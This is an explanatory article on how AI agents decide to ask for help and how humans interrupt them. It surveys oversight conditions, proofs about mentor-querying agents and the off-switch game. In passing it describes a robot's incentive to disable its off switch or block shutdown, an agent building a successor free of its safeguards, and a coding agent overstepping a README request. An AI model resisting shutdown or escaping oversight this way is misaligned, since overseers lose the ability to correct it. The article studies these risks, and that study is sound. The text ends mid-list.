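# When AI agents ask for help and when humans interrupt them

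## What it means for an agent to ask and for a human to interrupt

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to take actions as well as produce text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent by its tools, which let it run code, call outside services or send messages to other agents. Agents often work for minutes or hours without a person directing each step. An agent can therefore do harm before anyone checks what it is doing, so its designers usually include a way to return control to a person. The agent can stop and ask, or the person can interrupt it. An agent asks only about what it is unsure of, and a person stops only what looks wrong to them, so the two catch different errors and both miss some.

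Suppose an office's staff keep all their contracts, drafts, invoices and old photographs on one shared file store. The office manager tells an agent to tidy it by deleting duplicates, merging folders that overlap and moving old projects to an archive. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action, given everything it has done and seen so far. If the agent can hand a choice to the manager, the manager is its mentor. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses "mentor" in its proofs about mentor-querying agents to mean a human or a known-safe policy that selects an action when the agent requests it.

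A help request is a pause that the agent starts. For example, an agent that finds two folders named "Contracts 2024" whose contents differ by three files might stop and ask which one to keep. An interruption is a stop or takeover that the person starts, whether or not the agent has doubts. For example, a manager might press stop after seeing the agent rename a folder that the accounts department links to. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real users' sessions with coding agents, contains both. In one session, a user asked for a change to a README, the text file that introduces a software project, and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. In another session, the agent paused to confirm which workflow the user preferred and offered a set of options.

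Many agents also stop at approval steps fixed in advance, which are easy to confuse with requests for help. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an approval policy that requires it to ask before it leaves its sandbox (the restricted part of the computer where it works), uses the network or runs a command outside a trusted set. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default waits for the user to approve each action. Neither the agent nor the user chooses these pauses at the time. The agent stops because the action is on a list, even if it is sure what to do, and the user need not be watching. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates these arrangements by the user's role. A consultant gives advice when the agent seeks it, an approver can specify before the work starts which actions need sign-off, and an observer has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

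A fixed approval step can catch an error even when the agent is certain it is right, but it covers only the actions someone thought to list. A rule that requires approval for every deletion, for example, doesn't stop the agent from moving a folder without asking. Fixed steps can also prompt people too often. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) cites older human factors research warning that frequent confirmations lead to alarm fatigue and automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it.

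### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction between asking and interrupting is older than today's agents. Much of the work on it comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A teacher can help the learner avoid trials that would do too much damage, such as crashing an expensive robot. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) sorts the methods that use a teacher's advice by who starts the exchange. In "ask for help" methods, the learner measures its own confidence and requests advice when it is low. In the other main group, teachers give advice whenever they think it necessary, and García and Fernández observe that the learner then needs no mechanism for recognizing its own need. That is most of the case for interruption. They also note that somebody has to monitor the learner constantly,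 which may take too much time or money, and that the human teachers in these methods decided when to step in by feel, with no rule for the best moment.

Some systems fit neither group. García and Fernández describe one, by Rosenstein and Barto, that blends the two parties' choices into a single action:

a = k·a_E + (1 − k)·a_T

Here a_E is the learner's exploratory action, a_T is the teacher's action, and k is a weight between 0 and 1. The learner can set k to 1 when it is fully confident and move it towards 0 when it needs help. A teacher who has lost confidence in the learner can set k to 0.

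*Flexibly Instructable Agents* distinguished agent-initiated from instructor-initiated instruction in 1995, before the survey did, though its system supported only the agent-initiated kind. The system asked for instruction when it reached an impasse. Its designers left out interruptions because an instruction that arrives in the middle of a task can invalidate the agent's current reasoning. Other terms have since appeared. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) distinguishes student-initiated, teacher-initiated and jointly-initiated advice, and researchers in robot learning use the terms robot-gated and human-gated control.

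### What a help request needs

An agent can ask for help only if it registers doubt, which in practice means that a measurable quantity crosses a threshold and triggers a pause. For example, the agent in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014) learns to drive a simulated car on a busy highway by copying a human teacher. At every decision, it computes its confidence in the action it is about to take and the distance between the present situation and the most similar one in its training data. It acts alone only if the confidence is above one threshold and the distance is below another. Otherwise, it pauses and asks the teacher to demonstrate.

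Confidence alone is not enough to decide when an agent should ask for help. Chernova and Veloso describe training examples that form a ring around an empty middle. Many classifiers are most confident in the middle, where they have no experience, and the distance check is meant to catch this. Other measures of doubt have different flaws. García and Fernández discuss an early method by Clouse in which the learner counts as unsure when all its available actions have nearly the same estimated value. In a maze they nearly always do, since a wrong turn takes only a few steps to undo, so the measure is a poor guide to whether the learner needs help.

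The request also needs a correct answer. Chernova and Veloso's simulator paused while the agent waited for one, but few real settings do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers the harder situation in which several agents share one person's attention, so each question delays the reply to another. An agent there can search for the missing information, continue with other parts of the task, or ask. Counterintuitively, giving an agent more work that it can do without an answer can lead it to ask sooner, which adds to the human's load. Presumably, waiting holds the agent up less when it has other work to do.

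### What an interruption needs

An interruption doesn't depend on the agent's self-knowledge, but the person has to be watching, understand what they see, act in time, and have a switch that works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on law, psychology and philosophy for a similar list, in which the overseer needs causal power over the system, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to reduce the risk. An overseer whose stop button malfunctions lacks causal power. Self-control includes attention, so if supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails even though the person is willing and the button works. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, similarly requires providers to deliver high-risk systems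 in a form that lets overseers monitor them, interpret their output correctly, and stop them in a safe state.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, split the matter into two properties. Obedience belongs to the agent, and means that it shuts down whenever the human tells it to. (Why an agent would leave its switch alone is the subject of the off-switch game, a simple model of a robot and a human.) Vigilance belongs to the human. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever

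E[U | what the human can see] < E[U if the agent shuts down | what the human can see]

where U is the human's utility and E an expected value. The condition on both sides matters a great deal. Suppose that nearly all folder merges which look like this one on the manager's screen are harmless. Then letting this one proceed counts as vigilant, and the one bad merge among them goes through, with an obedient agent and a human who has done nothing wrong. The manager could stay vigilant by stopping everything, but then the store never gets tidied.

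Interrupting is also harder when the agent acts quickly or when the harm comes from a sequence of actions. Chernova and Veloso let a teacher correct a driving agent's mistakes, but had to slow the simulation from five frames a second to two before the teacher could do so accurately. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never stumble into it. In the file store, the agent might move salary records into a general "Finance" folder and, an hour later, open the folder to all staff because half the office had requested access. Each step looks like tidying on its own, but together they expose the salary records to the whole office.

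### Four cases

Put together, these conditions give four cases for any harmful action.

| | The human notices in time | The human does not notice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent registers doubt | A request or an interruption can stop it | Only a request can stop it |
| The agent registers no doubt | Only an interruption can stop it | Nothing stops it |

The bottom row contains confident errors, which are wrong actions that the agent takes without registering enough doubt to ask. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) gives an example from programming. Before any code existed, a model estimated a 45% chance of success on a task and identified a specific detail it might get wrong. After reading the finished patch, which looked sensible but was incorrect, it estimated 82%. An agent that asks whenever its estimate is below 60% would have asked before the work but not after it.

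Confident errors have at least two causes. The first is that the agent considers a danger but misjudges it. The tidying agent recognizes that someone may still be using an old project folder, puts the chance at 2% when it is nearer 40%, and archives the folder. This is a failure of calibration, the match between how sure an agent is and how often it is right, and better estimates would fix it. The second cause is an unknown unknown, a possibility that the agent does not represent or gives almost no weight. Suppose a billing program reads invoices every night from one exact location, but the agent's model of the file store doesn't include such programs, so it cannot estimate the chance that one exists. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) describes how an agent in a situation outside its learned world-model, its working picture of how its surroundings behave, gets no signal of uncertainty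 and carries on.

(Usage varies. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022), a study of software that predicts which students will succeed, applies "unknown unknown" to confident but wrong predictions in general. The narrower sense is more useful here, because it separates a danger that the agent underrates from one that it cannot consider.)

Whether an interruption can catch an unknown unknown depends on what the person watching knows. The bookkeeper who set up the billing program would try to stop the agent on seeing it move the invoices folder, but the office manager, who has never heard of the program, would think the agent was just tidying up.

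An agent can also ask about the wrong thing. For example, it might ask which of two names the manager prefers for the invoices folder, get a good answer, and then move the folder without asking about the move.

### A worked example

In an invented example, the agent takes 1,000 actions in the file store over a month, of which 20 are harmful. It asks about 12 of the 20, and the human answers correctly every time, which leaves 8 confident errors. A human who is also watching stops one in four of the harmful actions that remain.

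With requests alone, 8 harmful actions get through. With interruption alone, the human stops 5 of the 20 and 15 get through. With both, the human stops 2 of the 8 confident errors and 6 get through:

20 × (1 − 12/20) × (1 − 1/4) = 6

This sum leaves out the burden on the person answering the requests. If the agent also asks about one in twenty of the 980 harmless actions, it sends 49 needless questions along with the 12 useful ones. The person may not answer all 61 well, and carelessly approving two of the 12 harmful actions would let two more harmful actions go ahead.

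The calculation also assumes that the human is as likely to spot confident errors as any others, which is doubtful. A patch that looks sensible to the model reviewing it will often look sensible to a programmer too, and a manager who follows the work through the agent's summaries sees only what the agent included. If the human therefore stops only one in eight of the errors that look fine to the agent, 7 harmful actions get through with both triggers in place, and watching prevents half as many as it first seemed to.

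Testing each trigger separately would not reveal this. Without requests, the human might still stop 5 of the 20 actions: 4 of the 12 that the agent would have asked about and 1 of the other 8. The separate tests would still show 15 actions without an interruption and 8 without a request, and multiplying the two rates would predict 6 actions with neither.

How much the errors an agent catches by asking overlap with those a human catches by watching depends on the task. They hardly overlapped in Chernova and Veloso's driving simulator. An agent trained only through its own requests ended up touching other cars in 1.9% of time steps, typically because it merged too close and clipped a bumper. When the teacher could also correct mistakes after seeing them, the trained agent's collision rate fell to zero. The agent had been confident when it made those errors, so it had not asked for help, but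 anyone watching the road could see them.

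## Proofs about agents that decide when to ask

Chernova and Veloso's driving agent clipped other cars because it was confident at moments when it should have asked for help. Several researchers have found rules that provably make an agent ask in time, but each proof depends on what the agent can represent and whom it can ask.

The proofs deal with errors that nobody can undo. Kosoy (2019) gives a simple example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. An agent earns a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action a. If it takes action b, it moves to a state where it earns 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a trap. In a second world, b is the good action and a leads to the trap. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has no safe way to find out, and any method of learning does badly in at least one of the two. Most theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming there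 are no traps, or that the agent gets a fresh start after every episode.

Someone who knows which action is safe can solve the problem. In Kosoy's setup, the agent can delegate any step to an advisor, who acts in its place while the agent observes. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both how the environment responds and how the advisor behaves. From time to time, it samples one with probability proportional to its current belief in it and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every other hypothesis it has not discarded. If so, the agent goes ahead, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, it delegates.

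The advisor can be fairly poor at the task, as long as it avoids traps and has some small chance of taking the best action at each step. The agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible policy, still goes to zero as the agent plans further ahead, and delegations become rare. But the guarantee only becomes useful when the agent plans very far ahead. Kosoy's bound on regret grows with the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5. With ten hypotheses, the agent must plan about a million steps ahead before the bound drops below 1, the worst regret possible, even if every other constant equals 1.

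### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter let their agent have infinitely many world-models instead of a finite list. The models can be, for example, all the environments that a computer program could simulate, and each can depend on everything that has happened so far.

The agent starts with a prior weight w(ν) for each world-model ν. After every observation, it multiplies each weight by the observation's probability under that world-model, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives its posterior. It then ranks the world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β, such as 0.95. It ignores the rest when choosing what to do.

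The agent evaluates each policy by its worst case within this top set. The value V(π, ν) is the reward that policy π can expect in world-model ν, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent picks the policy π that maximizes

min V(π, ν) over all ν in the top set.

Suppose the tidying agent from the shared file store is deciding whether to move the invoices folder and has only three world-models (the numbers are invented).

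| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of moving the folder | Value of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing depends on where the folder is | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Some staff have bookmarked it | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| A billing program reads it every night | 0.03 | 0 | 0.6 |

An agent that maximized its average reward would move the folder, for an expected value of 0.77. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.95 would also move it, because the first two world-models cover 97% of the weight and the worst-case value of moving is 0.7. With β at 0.98, the third world-model joins the set, the worst-case value of moving falls to 0, and the agent leaves the folder alone.

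The agent then decides whether to ask. It draws one world-model at random from its posterior, along with one mentor-model, which is a guess at how the mentor behaves. It calculates X, the value that this mentor would get in this world. It compares X with Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy, plus a positive random amount Z. The agent hands the step to the mentor if

X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

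In the file store with β at 0.98, Y is 0.6. If the sampled mentor would get 0.9, and Z is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent asks 15% of the time.

The first condition mainly lets the agent learn. Without a mentor, a pessimistic agent would stick to what it already knew to be safe, even though the mentor may know something better. The second condition covers the case where every policy available to the agent could yield nothing. In the example, the agent avoids a possible disaster without asking about it, which is typical of the design. Pessimism provides most of the safety, and the mentor keeps the agent's performance from suffering.

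Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of asking goes to zero. They assume that the true environment is in the agent's model class, that the mentor's true policy is among the mentor-models, and that real rewards always stay above some small positive number.

The agent can also do better than its mentor. Suppose heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however high β is.

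Neither result gives a rate of convergence. Cohen and Hutter explain that traps rule out bounds on regret in environments this general, so the agent might need the mentor for a very long time. The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current situation, so ruling out earlier damage takes a separate theorem. An agent that wrecked the file store in its first week could still match the mentor from then on, since the mentor could do no better with a wrecked store.

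### Respecting precedent

The theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before, such as the invoices folder leaving its usual place. E must be simple enough for the agent's world-models to detect, but the designers don't have to describe it or even think of it. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice. Either the mentor takes the action that first brings E about, or E never happens. Here μ is the true environment, w(μ) is its prior weight, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event.

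The proof uses μ_E, a copy of the true environment μ in which all reward stops forever once E happens. Until then, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so each observation changes their weights by the same factor and the ratio between them, c_E, stays fixed. While μ_E is in the top set, any policy about to cause E has a worst case of 0. The agent therefore prefers some other policy with a worst case above 0 or, if there isn't one, asks the mentor.

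It remains to show that μ_E stays in the top set. The set leaves out less than 1 − β of the total weight, so it includes every world-model heavier than that. μ_E can drop out only if misleading observations lower the weight of the true environment, and the weight of μ_E with it. Cohen and Hutter limit the chance of this with Doob's martingale inequality, a standard result about fair bets. The chance that the true environment's weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c.

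The bound is easier to read once the constant is written out. Since c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ), the product c_E · w(μ) is simply w(μ_E), the prior weight of the world-model in which E ends all reward. Suppose that weight is 0.001 and the designers want a failure chance of at most 1%. Then

(1 − β) / 0.001 ≤ 0.01, so β must be at least 0.99999.

At that setting, μ_E drops out of the set only if it loses 99% of its weight, which has at most a 1 in 100 chance of happening. A β of 0.95 guarantees nothing here, though it looks cautious, because the formula gives 1 − 50 = −49.

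Cohen and Hutter point out that the designers can raise the weight of the truth by letting the mentor act for a while first. If μ starts with a weight of 0.01 and μ_E with 0.001, and the mentor's actions bring them to 0.9 and 0.09, a β of 0.9991 is then enough. But this can't change the ratio between the two, so if μ_E starts out a million times lighter than μ, it stays a million times lighter however long the mentor acts.

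If μ_E has no weight, there is no guarantee. This is a pure unknown unknown, since the agent has no world-model in which the event matters. But the theorem does make the problem smaller. The tidying agent needs only a world-model in which things go wrong, for whatever reason, once the invoices folder moves, and it can have one without knowing what a billing program is.

The drawback is that the agent treats harmless new events the same way. With β at 0.99999, it avoids or hands over any first-time event whose μ_E has a weight above 0.00001, which could include creating the store's first folder for 2027. The protection also ends once the event has happened. If the manager moves the invoices folder one day and the bookkeeper updates the program to match, the agent has a precedent for moving it again.

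### A simpler trigger

Ebtekar and Cohen's later paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), replaces the worst-case calculation with a change to the rewards the agent considers possible. The rewards it receives lie between 0 and 1, but its world-models allow for a reward of −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, trying something new could, by its models, gain the agent little and lose it a great deal. The agent maximizes expected reward as usual, and hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below.

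This agent's prior covers every environment that a program could simulate and gives shorter programs more weight. Every simple event therefore has a world-model in which it brings −L from then on, and the weight of that world-model depends on how long a program must be to detect the event. If the shortest such program has K(E) bits, the agent's own policy never triggers E before a mentor does, provided that

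L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a fixed constant C. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee holds only with high probability and weakens if the true environment has a low prior weight. This one holds outright, and the weight of the true environment doesn't appear in it.

It still has a cost. Every extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the L that the agent needs. The expected number of times that low confidence makes the agent hand over, across its whole life, is at most

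(L / (1 − γ)) · ln(1 / w(μ)),

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. That limit doubles along with L, so protection against subtler events may mean many more requests.

The agent also hands over to its mentors at random times so that it can learn from them, and these handovers slowly become rarer. On the schedule that Ebtekar and Cohen use in their proof, with γ at 0.99, the mentors would still choose about 70% of the actions around the millionth step, and their share would fall to 10% only after some 50 billion steps. A designer could choose another schedule but would need a new proof.

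Ebtekar and Cohen list further limits. The agent can't tell good novelties from bad ones, so it misses any improvement that depends on an outcome its mentors could never reach. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who takes over later may be unable to stop it. Finally, no one can run the agent as defined, because no computer can calculate its prior.

A real system would have to use a learned approximation, and *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines how much of the guarantee would still hold. If the approximate value differs from the threshold by more than its error, the agent makes the same decision about handing over as the ideal agent. A designer can also raise the threshold by the size of the error, so that the agent never skips a request that the ideal agent would make.

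The approximation's error is hard to know. Training constrains a model's predictions only in situations that come up in training, and a planner tends to pick branches where its model is too optimistic. The approximation may therefore be least accurate in new situations, where the agent most needs to ask. Suwandi also constructs a case in which matching the ideal agent's decisions about when to hand over does not ensure that the agent avoids the event, since the agent must also choose well when it doesn't hand over.

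### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

The agents described so far measure doubt by weighing hypotheses, which requires a prior that includes the true hypothesis and, usually, an impossible amount of calculation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure doubt by distance instead. Their agent asks for help when its situation is too far from any in which the mentor has already approved the action it is considering.

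In their model, the agent sees an input in each round, which describes its situation, and either acts or asks. The payoff for an action is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, if none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product of the payoffs:

μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T.

Multiplying payoffs penalizes small risks much more than averaging them does. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has a nearly perfect average, but its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is only 37%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell define regret as the mentor's product minus the agent's. They want both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to go to zero as T grows. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in life people find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

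The agent therefore needs some way to apply an answer to a new case. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume what they call local generalization. If the agent is in situation x and takes the action that the mentor would take in x′, its payoff differs from that of the mentor's action in x by at most

L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant (unrelated to the L in the golden handcuffs). In other words, advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one.

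This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds can face an environment where its regret approaches 1. Catastrophe is then almost certain for the agent, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

To see why, suppose that the inputs are points on a line, which the environment divides into 10,000 equal sections. Each section has its own correct action, and knowing one section's answer doesn't help with the others. With L = 1, a wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing disaster. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 times learns the answer for at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, and is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Together, these small risks reduce its chance of avoiding disaster to roughly 1 in 77,000.

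The agent fails because the mentor's policy has no pattern to learn. The positive result assumes that the policy belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn by ordinary methods if errors were harmless. Either the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how many errors an opponent can force a learner to make, or it must have a finite VC dimension and the environment must be unable to concentrate its inputs on a few awkward points. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations in which policies from the class can produce every possible pattern of actions.

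The first part of the algorithm is a standard learning method called Hedge, which keeps a weight for each candidate policy, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. In each round, Hedge proposes an action. The second part compares the current situation with the most similar one in which the mentor, when asked, chose that same action. If the two are similar enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

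Hedge limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the distance check limits how much each departure adds to the chance of catastrophe. If the distance threshold is 0.001, L is 1 and the agent departs from the mentor 50 times, those departures add at most 5 percentage points to that chance. With the right threshold, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help go to zero as T grows.

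Chernova and Veloso's driving agent also used a distance check, along with a confidence threshold, and this proof shows that such a check works if the measure of distance captures what matters. Plaut and colleagues require the agent only to detect whether its situation is close to an earlier one, not to describe it in full. But the tidying agent might have asked about a dozen finance folders and been told to archive each one. The invoices folder resembles them in name, size and age. Unless the measure of distance also accounts for which programs read a folder, the agent will archive it without asking, which is another confident error, this time caused by the measure of distance.

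### Earning reward where errors are permanent

An agent might avoid catastrophe by doing nothing, but people also want it to accomplish something. The 2024 paper ended with the question of whether an agent could also earn high reward in an environment with irreversible actions and no resets. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can.

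Regret here compares the rewards from two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the mentor. If the mentor's first action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the agent's leads to one that always gives 0, the agent's regret after T steps is T − 1. This is stricter than Cohen and Hutter's comparison, which starts from the agent's current position and so doesn't count errors the agent has already made.

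The proof splits regret into the loss from ending up in worse situations than the mentor and the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the situations the agent does reach. Both are small for any agent that avoids catastrophe in the sense of the 2024 model. If R is that agent's total regret in the earlier model (measured with sums of payoffs instead of products), its regret here is at most (T + 1) · R. Since R goes to zero as T grows, the average regret per step does too, so the same algorithm works unchanged.

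Kosoy had already proved a regret bound for environments with traps, but only for a finite number of states, where an agent with enough time can ask about every one. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many, because a real agent hardly ever sees the same situation twice. But their agent is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's performance, while Kosoy's approaches the best possible performance even with a mediocre advisor.

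Their agent also asks many questions. The number grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps if n is 1, and about 530,000 if n is 10. A file store would need far more than ten dimensions. The agent asks so often partly because it starts with no data and has to cover the whole space of situations with questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of examples could reduce the number considerably.

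### What the proofs assume

Each of these agents depends on something its designers must get right in advance. The agents of Kosoy, of Cohen and Hutter, and of Ebtekar and Cohen need the true environment to be among their hypotheses. The agents that use distance need no prior over environments, but they do need a known class of policies that contains the mentor's and a reliable way to tell whether two situations are alike. Plaut and colleagues compare this last requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat two very different cases as alike.

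The proofs also assume a mentor who is available at every step and answers before anything else happens. If nobody is available, an agent might be able to decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent with no mentor that abstains when its input looks too unfamiliar. It can still learn from inputs that are only slightly unusual, where an error would not be catastrophic. Abstaining suits an agent that manages files, since leaving a folder alone rarely hurts anyone, but it would not suit one driving a car in the middle of a motorway.

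Finally, the mentor has to be safe, because the results of Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round has a 63% chance of causing at least one over 10,000 rounds, and an agent with zero regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

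Being a safe mentor is less demanding than it sounds in one respect, because the mentor needs to know only one safe action, while someone who interrupts must recognize every dangerous one. It is more demanding in another respect. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits whatever the agent and the other mentors have already done, and a person who would never have got into a situation may not know how to get out of it.

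In the file store, the agent could satisfy every other assumption, stop before moving the invoices folder, and let the office manager decide. The manager, who has never heard of the billing program, would move the folder. This would not contradict any of the theorems here. Kosoy's theorem would not apply, because it assumes an advisor who never enters a trap, and the others allow the mentor to cause the harm.

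## The off-switch game, where the robot waits for a verdict

The agents in these proofs hand over control because their designers gave them a rule for doing so. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether a robot without such a rule would still let a person stop it. A robot with almost any goal does worse at that goal once it is off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot can instead have an incentive to leave the switch working if it is trying to serve a person and is unsure what that person wants.

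The game has one human and one robot, and the robot is considering a single action. The action has a value U to the human, positive if the action would help and negative if it would do harm. The human knows U, but the robot doesn't and instead assigns a probability to each value U might take. The robot's only aim is to get the human the highest value it can.

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and the human then either lets the robot go ahead or switches it off.

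| Robot's move | Value if the human would allow the action | Value if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Announce and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to wait as

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The first term is the value that the robot expects from waiting. The second is the best it can expect without the human, since it would act if E[U] were positive and switch itself off otherwise.

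Suppose the human is rational, and so allows the action if U is at least 0 and presses the switch if it isn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could fall on either side of zero. The robot can reason that if the human lets it proceed, the action must be good, and if the human stops it, the action must be bad. Waiting therefore yields the larger of U and 0 in every case, while a robot that decides alone has to make one choice for all cases. The gain from waiting is

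Δ = min( P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] ).

If the robot would otherwise have acted, Δ is the expected harm the human prevents. If it would otherwise have switched itself off, Δ is the expected benefit the human preserves.

This is a case of the standard result in decision theory that free information never has negative value to someone who uses it well. The human's decision gives the robot free information about whether U is above or below zero, but only if the decision depends on U. If the human pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about U from the press and would do at least as well by deciding alone.

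### What waiting is worth

Suppose the tidying agent is about to move the invoices folder. It puts the chance that the move helps at 0.8, with a value of +10, and the chance that it breaks something at 0.2, with a value of −30 (the numbers are invented). Acting at once has an expected value of

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

If the agent waits for a manager who knows the answer, only the good moves go ahead. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so Δ is 6.

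Now suppose the agent is more confident and puts the two chances at 0.999 and 0.001. Acting is worth 9.96 and waiting is worth 9.99, so Δ is 0.03 and the agent still slightly prefers to wait. If waiting lowers the payoff by 0.1 because the manager has to stop and read the question, the agent acts alone. With these payoffs, it would then wait only if it put the chance of harm above 1 in 300.

The agent makes this comparison using its own estimate of the harm, which may be wrong. If moves like this one break something one time in five, asking would carry a penalty of 0.1 and prevent an expected harm of 6, but the confident agent doesn't ask. The effect is even stronger when the agent doesn't know that harm is possible. An agent whose model of the file store contains nothing that the move could break gives no weight to negative values of U. Its Δ is exactly 0, so any penalty for asking, however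 small, makes it act alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct. But making the robot doubt everything would leave it of little use. They consider a version of the game in which the robot first gets a noisy hint about the human's preference. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the hint justifies. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but lowers the value it produces, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

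### Leaving the switch alone and asking are one move

When the robot waits, it tells the human what it is about to do and leaves the off switch working. The human gets a turn only if the robot chooses to wait, so every press of the switch follows that choice. Waiting is therefore a help request, despite the game's name, and switching the robot off is one of the possible answers.

In real systems, whether an agent asks for help is separate from whether a user can stop it. A coding agent can carry on without asking, and the user can still stop it. The off-switch game has no separate move for this, so a robot that continues without asking is treated the same as one that sabotages its switch. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, explicitly interpret any decision not to defer as disabling the switch.

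*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) keeps the restriction in a game with many steps. At each step, the agent chooses to "play" or "ask", and the human chooses at the same time to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change or halt the agent's action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. If the agent plays, its action goes through even if the human chose to oversee. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to model settings where forcing an agent to stop is impractical or impossible, and to isolate what would make an agent defer voluntarily.

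Overman and Bayati prove that if the two players' rewards are linked in a particular way and asking is a burden, an agent that gains by acting where it used to ask does not make the human worse off. The designer has to set up the rewards so that these conditions hold. When they trained two language models to play the two roles on simulated tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, the models committed fewer safety violations.

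*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats resisting a command and declining to consult the human as separate choices. In its version of the game, the human can send a shutdown command along with information about their preferences. The robot can defer to the human, but it also has a distinct move, BLOCK, that prevents the shutdown. Other researchers impose the interruption from outside, so the robot has no choice about it.

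### When the human makes mistakes

The basic game assumes that the human always knows best. As a counterexample, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving, so a responsible designer wouldn't put an off switch within the toddler's reach.

"The Off-Switch Game" also proves an extreme version of this, in which a robot that is certain of U has a reason to accept the human's decision only if the human is perfectly rational. By the robot's estimate, any disagreement is the human's mistake.

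Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the robot's best move for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The answer depends on only five numbers:

- p, the probability that the action is good
- G, its average benefit if it is good
- H, its average harm if it is bad
- r₊, the human's chance of judging correctly if the action is good
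- r₋, the human's chance of judging correctly if the action is bad

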